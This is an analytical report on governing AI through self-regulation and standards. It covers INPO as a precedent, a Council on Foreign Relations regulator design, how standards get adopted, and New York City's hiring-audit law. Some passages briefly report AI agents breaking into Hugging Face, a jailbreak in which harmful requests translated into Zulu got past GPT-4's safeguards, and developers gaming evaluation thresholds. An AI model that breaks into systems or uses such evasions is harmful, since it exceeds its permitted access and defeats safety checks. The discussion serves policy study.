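The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the favorite example of supporters of self-regulation. American utilities founded it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and pay for it. Its board consists entirely of nuclear utility executives, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO should have been useless, by the same argument that critics make against issuer-paid ratings.

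INPO has a reputation for toughness. It sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to inspect each plant and give it a numerical grade. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. In its first 15 years it persuaded several companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and in response a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

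GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes that INPO has no legal power over utilities. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does, and it can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC INPO's assessments of members, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked intervention by the NRC.

Utilities also have strong financial reasons to want one another inspected strictly. INPO's grades affect what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that US liability law in effect makes nuclear plants insure each other, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. A serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of INPO, refers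 to this shared danger.

The evidence that INPO itself made plants safer is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. According to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, and the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. But because every utility joined, researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did in the chemical industry. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the safety record, but nobody can say how much.

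When a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman William Reilly praised INPO's "great success" as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. The model may also depend on a settled group of members, since E&E News reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join.

### How AI developers compare

| What seems to have helped INPO | Frontier AI developers in December 2026 |
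|---|---|
| Few members (27 at one count) | Also few |
| Every operator belongs | No; the planned Standards Authority doesn't expect Meta in its first round |
| One company's accident threatens the rest | Partly |
| Members hardly compete | No; competition is intense |
| Insurers use the inspection grades | Only in small private schemes such as AIUC-1 |
| A regulator can shut down a bad performer | In the EU, for models on the market; the US has only improvised |
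| Inspectors broadly agree on good practice | Not for the newest models |

Developers share some of the nuclear industry's fear. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people demanded new rules for every frontier developer. But an AI company can also gain from a competitor's accident, because customers can switch chatbots much more easily than a household can switch nuclear plants. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between utilities, which must have made it easier for them to open their plants to one another's staff. Anthropic would be much less willing to let a Google engineer study how it trains its models.

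An AI self-regulator could create some of these conditions deliberately. Its members could contract to cover part of one another's losses from a serious incident, which would give each a reason to vote for strict inspections. The terms would need antitrust review. Companies would find it harder to create a regulator that can shut them down. Until Congress creates one, a voluntary body like the planned Standards Authority looks more like Responsible Care than like INPO.

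### The Council on Foreign Relations design

The most careful attempt to deal with industry funding is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published it on 23 July 2026, while the White House was considering the FINRA model. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Kat Duffy is at the Council. They accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but they list five questions that the proposals leave open.

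| Question | The problem | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies that fund their own evaluators resemble issuers that pay for ratings | Separate the main functions and their funding |
| National security | Some findings will be secret, and spies will want them | A small group with security clearance advises on tests but doesn't write them; disclosure has three levels |
| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may not trust an American body funded by industry | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups; protect money for testing effects on rights |
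| Access and talent | Developers grant access one release at a time and employ most of the experts | Tie funding over several years to access, including to unreleased models; build careers for evaluators |
| Measurement | Benchmarks wear out, and models change after a test | Certify processes and continuous monitoring; call early results provisional |

Nguyen and colleagues would separate specifications, infrastructure and evaluation. Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and no money from an AI company should influence them. Infrastructure means shared testing tools, which developers would pay for through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Evaluation would go to institutions with a record of serving the public. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing one like RAND, which has long done classified research, with a civil rights group like the Center for Democracy & Technology.

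They prefer this separation to relying on a board with a public majority. In the podcast *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), recorded after the article came out, Duffy points out that a public representative from a state that depends on an industry may want the same things as the industry. INPO's record also suggests that the board's composition isn't decisive, since its board was made up entirely of insiders and still backed strict inspections.

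### Testing the design against the evidence

Separating the functions did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, where the government set the pollution limits and private auditors did the measuring, because the plants chose and paid the auditors. The Council's design needs rules about who picks the evaluator for each model and who repeats the evaluator's tests, but the article proposes neither random assignment nor back-checks. Its plan to commit developers to several years of funding and access would help, because a company couldn't immediately punish a bad report, though it could still bargain when the agreement came up for renewal.

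The evidence for keeping industry money out of specification-writing is mixed. Under Responsible Care, companies wrote codes that called for less pollution without specifying an amount. But INPO's members help develop its standards, which have a reputation for being demanding. A complete ban on industry money therefore isn't always necessary, but it seems a sensible precaution for AI, where companies have less reason than nuclear utilities to want strict rules for everyone.

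Paying for infrastructure can also give developers influence. Suppose they fund a shared testing platform that handles single questions well but can't follow an agent through a day's work. Even if the specification called for tests of agents, evaluators would have no practical way to run them. On the podcast, Tabassi also warns that if developers know the threshold, they can test their models privately and submit them only once they expect to pass. A shared platform could make that easier. Evaluators would need some private test material and a say in what the platform can do.

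### Who would pay for the specifications

Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral funding would come from. A team of 30 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which is far less than a full testing programme but one and a half times what Congress gives CAISI. Public funding would protect the specifications from developers' influence, but not from the kind of political interference that CAISI has faced.

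Charitable foundations could contribute money, though a foundation that invests in AI companies would also have a conflict of interest. Allied governments could share the cost, which would help with legitimacy and prevent any single government from ending the work by cutting its budget. But they would probably expect a say in the text of the standards, and agreement would take longer.

A compulsory levy on developers would be more reliable, and there is a precedent in American accounting. The private board that writes the country's accounting standards used to depend partly on voluntary contributions, but in 2002 Congress replaced these with a compulsory fee on companies that sell shares to the public. The companies still pay, but none can stop because it dislikes a new rule. Thomas's proposal to charge sellers of computing power would work in a similar way.

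A levy would break the Council's rule against industry money, taken literally, but the rule seems too strict in this case. The main risk to independence is that a company can threaten to withhold its money, and a tax-like fee set by law removes that threat. Developers could still lobby Congress to lower the fee, but they would have to do it in public and on behalf of everyone who pays.

### Money, knowledge and conflicts

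The usual defence of industry funding is that nobody else has the money or the expertise. Nguyen and colleagues largely agree, writing that industry "can fund and staff most of what is missing." They object only to industry running the process, because companies can't be neutral when organising rules for themselves.

Developers are partly responsible for the lack of outside experts. Nguyen complains on the podcast that they hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are none. The article suggests scholarships in return for public service, and stable careers so that people don't treat evaluation as a stepping stone to a job at a developer. These measures would take years to produce many experienced evaluators, so a new body would have to borrow them for now.

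INPO shows that borrowing staff from industry can work. Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists loaned employees and evaluators from other plants among the reasons for its success. Someone who has run a reactor knows which shortcuts operators take, and an engineer who has trained frontier models would know where a developer's safety tests are likely to be weak.

But AI engineers on loan may have a much larger personal stake in the result. Many hold shares in their employer, and a harsh report on a competitor could make those shares more valuable. A lenient report might be just as tempting if they hoped to work for the company they were inspecting. A standards body could let them explain systems and suggest attacks, but leave the final judgment to permanent staff with no shares in any developer. It could also bar those staff for a year or two from joining a company they had assessed,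 though it would have to pay them enough to accept that.

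## What makes organisations adopt a standard

Most developers could ignore even an excellent robustness test written by an independent committee. Some technical standards spread without pressure because a company that ignores them suffers immediately. Hardly anyone would buy a phone that can't join a Wi-Fi network, for example. But a developer that skips a robustness test may lose nothing for years, and when its system fails, the loss often falls on someone else. Standards for robustness and auditability therefore probably need pressure from laws, customers or insurers. Even a legal duty may not be enough, as New York City found when it required audits of hiring software.

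### How each channel changes a developer's costs

Suppose a small European firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and has never had a quality management system. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) cites an EU estimate that such a firm would spend roughly €200,000 to bring one high-risk product into line with the AI Act. The report, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws lessons for AI from banking, workplace safety and other fields. The other sums in this example are invented. Several things could persuade the firm to spend the €200,000.

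The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to hiring software from December 2027, so a firm that makes it will have to spend most of the money needed to follow a standard even if it doesn't adopt one. The main benefit of a harmonised standard such as EN 18286 is that the firm doesn't have to guess what a regulator will accept. This helps a firm without lawyers a good deal, but is much less useful to the developer of a customer-service agent, which probably has no high-risk duties to meet.

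Legislators can also offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits or penalties if it follows a named standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. If the hiring firm has a 2% chance each year of losing a €3 million claim, its expected annual loss is €60,000. A safe harbour that blocked half of such claims would save it €30,000 a year, so the firm would need almost seven years to recover the €200,000. The safe harbour would also leave some wrongly rejected applicants without compensation, which is hard to justify if the standard doesn't make the software fairer.

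A big customer can make adopting a standard profitable much sooner. If a city government buys only from certified suppliers, and its contract would bring the firm €200,000 a year in profit, the firm recovers its costs in the first year. The ICC wants governments to put existing standards into their purchasing rules instead of writing their own requirements, partly because this would reach small companies that have never heard of the standards committees. Narayanan and colleagues cite LEED, a private American standard for sustainable buildings, as a precedent. Government agencies made it a baseline for their own construction and renovation, and it is now common across North America. Government demand probably helped, though LEED also gave property developers something to advertise to tenants.

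Private customers can do the same through their contracts. Biometric Update's *Unico adds ISO 42001 AI governance certification to identity platform* reported in July 2026 that AI governance was becoming a purchasing requirement alongside security and privacy certificates. Unico, which verifies people's identities for banks and other businesses, had just obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its competitors Suprema, Facewatch and Daon had received theirs in the preceding months. When several rivals hold a certificate, a bank may rule out a company without one before looking at its product.

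Insurers have less influence over the hiring firm if they offer only a discount. Ten per cent off a €40,000 premium saves the firm only €4,000 a year. Refusing to insure it would matter far more, since many customers won't sign a contract with an uninsured supplier. After heavy losses to ransomware, cyber insurers began to refuse cover to companies that let staff log in with only a password. They could see from their claims that passwords alone were a problem. Insurers don't yet have many claims involving AI agents, so they can't easily tell which standards reduce losses.

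A certification mark helps a careful firm only if customers can distinguish it from a careless competitor's. Buyers can now check management-system certificates in an international database, IAF CertSearch. Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, says the database also alerts them when a certificate's status changes. More than 65,000 people had opened accounts by January 2025. Johnston helps to run the database and has an interest in promoting it, but a buyer who can find out that a supplier's certificate has lapsed has an advantage over one who sees only a logo.

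Training and free tools reduce the €200,000 itself. Web encryption is an encouraging example. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates, with software that installs and renews them automatically. By its account, the share of page loads that used encryption rose from 58% in mid-2017 to 81% in early 2020. But Google's Chrome browser began labelling unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018, which gave website owners a new reason to use encryption.

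AI developers can already use free testing tools, such as Singapore's AI Verify toolkit and Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. A small firm that would never build its own testing system might well use one. The danger is that the tests included in a tool become the only ones anyone runs. Whoever maintains a popular tool can therefore influence practice about as much as the committee that wrote the standard.

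### Certificates and surveys

ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest AI standard to look for in the records, because companies can get certificates for it. But it isn't among the 16 standards listed in ISO's annual survey of certificates, as reported in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The survey counts 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and it includes one standard with only 26.

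Later totals will need careful interpretation. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) says that the survey counts accredited certificates, so it misses companies that used an unaccredited certifier. Changes in reporting can also alter the figures dramatically. The 2024 count for ISO 9001 was 76% higher than the 2023 count of 837,978, but so many companies are very unlikely to have adopted the standard in a single year, nearly four decades after it first appeared.

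Accredited certification for AI also started slowly. Britain's national accreditation body approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, in November 2025, almost two years after the standard came out (BSI, 2025). BSI already had Dutch accreditation. In June 2026 Typeform, which makes online forms, still described itself as one of the earliest companies to be certified (Typeform, 2026). This is a marketing claim, but it suggests that certificates were still uncommon.

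The companies that announce certificates do different kinds of work. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, announced one in January 2025. Typeform and Unico build AI into other products, and KPMG Canada (2026) is an accounting and consulting firm. Counting certificates would give all four equal weight, although a weakness in Anthropic's processes could affect far more people than one in Typeform's.

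Surveys include organisations that have adopted a standard without getting a certificate, but the recent ones are hard to interpret. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* gives BSI's figures. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* covers all standards, not just those for AI.

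| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| BSI, October 2025 | Business leaders worldwide; the announcement gives no sample size | 26% said their organisation was "taking steps to align to ISO/IEC 42001" |
| ISACA, 2026 | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, security and related jobs | 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025; 25% had no active policy |
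| IFAN, 2025 | 861 respondents, mostly from smaller companies and European organisations | Quality and safety were the main reasons to adopt standards; regulation and suppliers' requirements also drove everyday use |

"Taking steps to align" could mean anything from hiring an auditor to asking a colleague to read the standard. BSI also sells certification, so it gains if companies believe their competitors are getting ahead. The ISACA poll is larger and its question is more definite, but it covers policies rather than standards. Of its respondents, 56% didn't know how long it would take their organisation to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether it had a documented process for shutting one down. Some of them may work in another department, but their jobs involve technology risk, and a company that had put a management-system standard into practice should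 have told them.

None of the three surveys sampled AI developers specifically, so they can't show how many developers know a given standard or how many changed a product because of it.

### New York City's audit law

New York City was early to use legal compulsion. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by race and sex, and post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

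The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%), the women's ratio is 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies as long as it publishes the number.

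For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students check 391 employers for the audits, a few months after enforcement began. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on two job sites, as a determined applicant might. The employers came mainly from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so they probably offered more professional jobs than the city as a whole.

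| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might have used no such tool, sent its notices by email, or decided that the law didn't apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could rent the same software, and only one would need an audit because it gave the software's score more weight than any other factor. An outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

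Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour.

The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but employers had a clear reason to. They calculate that an employer could be fined at most $547,500 for a year without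 a published audit. If an employer thought it had a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost was about $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 could give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and no federal safe harbour protected employers that published.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 bias audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024, after more than a year of searching. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit that the researchers could find, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. New York City kept no central collection, and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one, so researchers could compare those audits across years only if they had saved copies.

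Missing data could also hide a bad result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, and another 40 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool advanced ten of them, the true ratio would be 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools with acceptable published results could fail the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data.

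A technical standard could have helped here. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules left the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law created demand for audits before there was an agreed way to do them.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors phoned the city's helpline to test the complaints system, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency had found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found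 at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it was unlikely to have seen such evidence, because the law lets employers decide whether it covers them and most test complaints were misdirected. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, which may produce better information.

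This history supports compulsion only when outsiders can tell which organisations the rule covers, results go into a public register, and hiding a bad result leaves an organisation worse off than publishing it. A duty to publish AI agents' robustness results would have the same problem if each developer could decide that its product wasn't an agent.

### Price, copyright, volume and language

The ICC blames low adoption on unclear regulation and on organisations' lack of awareness and expertise. Cost matters too, though the text of a standard usually accounts for little of it. Narayanan and colleagues report that a private standard may cost hundreds of dollars, while BSI charged about $480 an hour to review the technical documentation for medical devices. At that rate, 40 hours of review would cost $19,200.

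The price of standards documents won't deter a firm that has decided to spend €200,000 on compliance. But it might deter a two-person start-up that only wants to see what a standard involves, or a journalist or rejected applicant who wants to check a company's claims. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that professional associations set up funds to pay for access. They point to the American Society of Safety Professionals, whose $180 annual membership includes access to industry standards.

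Copyright causes more trouble when a law refers to a private standard. The standard's owner keeps the copyright, so a company may have to buy part of the rules it must follow. Narayanan and colleagues note that the alternative, for standards cited in American federal regulations, was to travel to Washington and read a paper copy. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled that it was fair use for the campaign group Public.Resource.Org to post such standards online for free.

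The same group won a broader victory in Europe. It and an Irish group, Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that judgment.

The Court reasoned that a manufacturer that doesn't follow a harmonised standard doesn't get the presumption of conformity, and may face a long and costly effort to prove that its product complies. It concluded that this legal effect makes such standards part of EU law. Because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the Commission had no right to refuse it.

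The ruling lets people obtain a harmonised standard from the Commission, but it doesn't abolish copyright in standards or give a general right to republish or sell them. By the same reasoning, a developer should be able to get EN 18286 from the Commission now that the EU has cited it in the Official Journal. The ruling doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001, because that isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

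Free access to standards threatens the income of bodies that depend on sales. If a national standards body sells 2,000 copies of a text at €150 each, it earns €300,000, but many of those buyers would take a free copy instead. In late 2024 ISO and IEC challenged the Commission in the EU's General Court over the release of European standards based on their work. They might also become less willing to let European committees reuse their texts, which would leave developers with even more separate standards to deal with.

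Standards bodies could replace the lost sales with public money, higher membership fees or income from training and certification. Public money would suit standards that have legal force, since governments already pay to publish other laws. Higher fees would make it harder for small companies and charities to take part. A body that depended on income from certification would have a reason to write standards that require a lot of it.

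Even if standards were free, a developer would still have to find the right ones among hundreds. The ICC says standards bodies add to that number by starting new projects for new trends when small changes to an existing standard would do. It recommends practical guides and open-source tools, which users can develop outside the slow formal process.

Language limits both who can read a standard and what its tests cover. ISO's official languages are English, French and Russian, and national bodies arrange most other translations. Tests written in English can miss serious weaknesses. In 2023, researchers at Brown University showed that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu often got them past GPT-4's safeguards. Newer models may be better at refusing these translated requests, but a company in southern Africa would want tests in the languages its customers speak.

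### Institutions that spread standards

The Alan Turing Institute runs Britain's AI Standards Hub with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. The Hub opened in 2022 and offers a searchable catalogue, training materials and events. Its introductory guide is useful to a company that has never dealt with a standards body. It explains basics such as how British experts influence international standards through "mirror committees" at BSI, which follow the work of ISO committees and agree a national position. The catalogue has also helped researchers, including Schiff, who used it to study how standards overlap.

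The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched a similar tool in Geneva in 2025. According to the ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), its AI Standards Exchange Database includes its own standards and those of ISO, IEC, the IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force. Catalogues make standards easier to find, but a small firm that gets 60 search results still needs help choosing which to read.

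In a CSET proposal, Narayanan and colleagues call on Congress to create a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office in the Commerce Department to provide that kind of help. The office would hire technical experts and build relationships with companies before any federal AI rules took effect, giving companies, especially small businesses, time to prepare.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, keeps its advisers separate from its inspectors. A small factory can ask for a free visit from a state consultant, who doesn't report violations to the inspectors. Inspections stop while the case is open, but the factory must correct the problems before the case closes. Under a similar arrangement, a small AI developer could show an adviser its weak logs without inviting a fine.

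OSHA's compliance specialists carried out more than 6,200 outreach activities in the 2022 fiscal year, reaching 2.7 million people. These figures measure effort but don't show how many workplaces became safer. An AI office would need to measure results from the start, for example by checking whether the firms it advised went on to do better on attack tests than similar firms still on its waiting list.

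Eswatini, a southern African country of about 1.2 million people, opened the newest of these institutions on 27 October 2026. Its standards authority set up an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence with AICE Africa, which works on AI governance. According to allAfrica, the centre plans to train standards officers, auditors and regulators, and to build a laboratory that tests AI systems against international standards while allowing for African languages, data and infrastructure. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard reports that it also plans an African AI Standards Baseline Report to guide regulators and businesses.

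The centre is too new to have had much effect. The laboratory is still a proposal, and the partners say that certification will depend on tested assessment methods, qualified staff and accreditation. That order is sensible, because a hospital in Mbabane would learn very little from a certificate issued by a laboratory without reliable methods. In the meantime, local buyers must rely on assessments mostly designed elsewhere.

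The British hub has been running for much longer, but its influence on developers is also hard to judge. Visitors and completed courses are easy to count, but a more useful figure would be how many companies tested a system differently because of something they learned there, and that doesn't seem to be public.

### Certificates as badges

As demand for certificates grows, more companies will want one for its own sake. Typeform says in its announcement that customers are asking whether they can trust the companies building AI, and it offers its certificate as independent assurance. KPMG Canada says getting certified gave it experience it can share with clients facing the same questions. Neither motive is improper, and both companies may have improved their procedures in the process. But most of the commercial benefit to each company comes from holding the certificate, whether or not its AI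 systems have become more robust.

Customers and journalists can easily read too much into an audit. An employer could publish terrible audit results and still comply with New York's law on hiring software, but Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports that the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Similarly, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, but customers may take it as a verdict on the company's products. The certified system may also be narrow. Unico's, for example, is for a single identity platform.

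A badge is worth even less if companies can choose the most lenient certifier, which Narayanan and colleagues warn may happen without accreditation. In its announcement, BSI mentions fears of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, though this warning favours accredited firms like BSI. Accreditation should remove incompetent certifiers, but clients would still choose and pay the ones that remained.

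Buyers can act on this without waiting for a new law. A bank considering a certified supplier can ask which products the certificate covers, which of the standard's controls the supplier left out, and why. It can also ask for the results of attack tests, including how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. A supplier that wanted only the certificate will find these results the hardest to provide, because it can't produce them without having run the tests.
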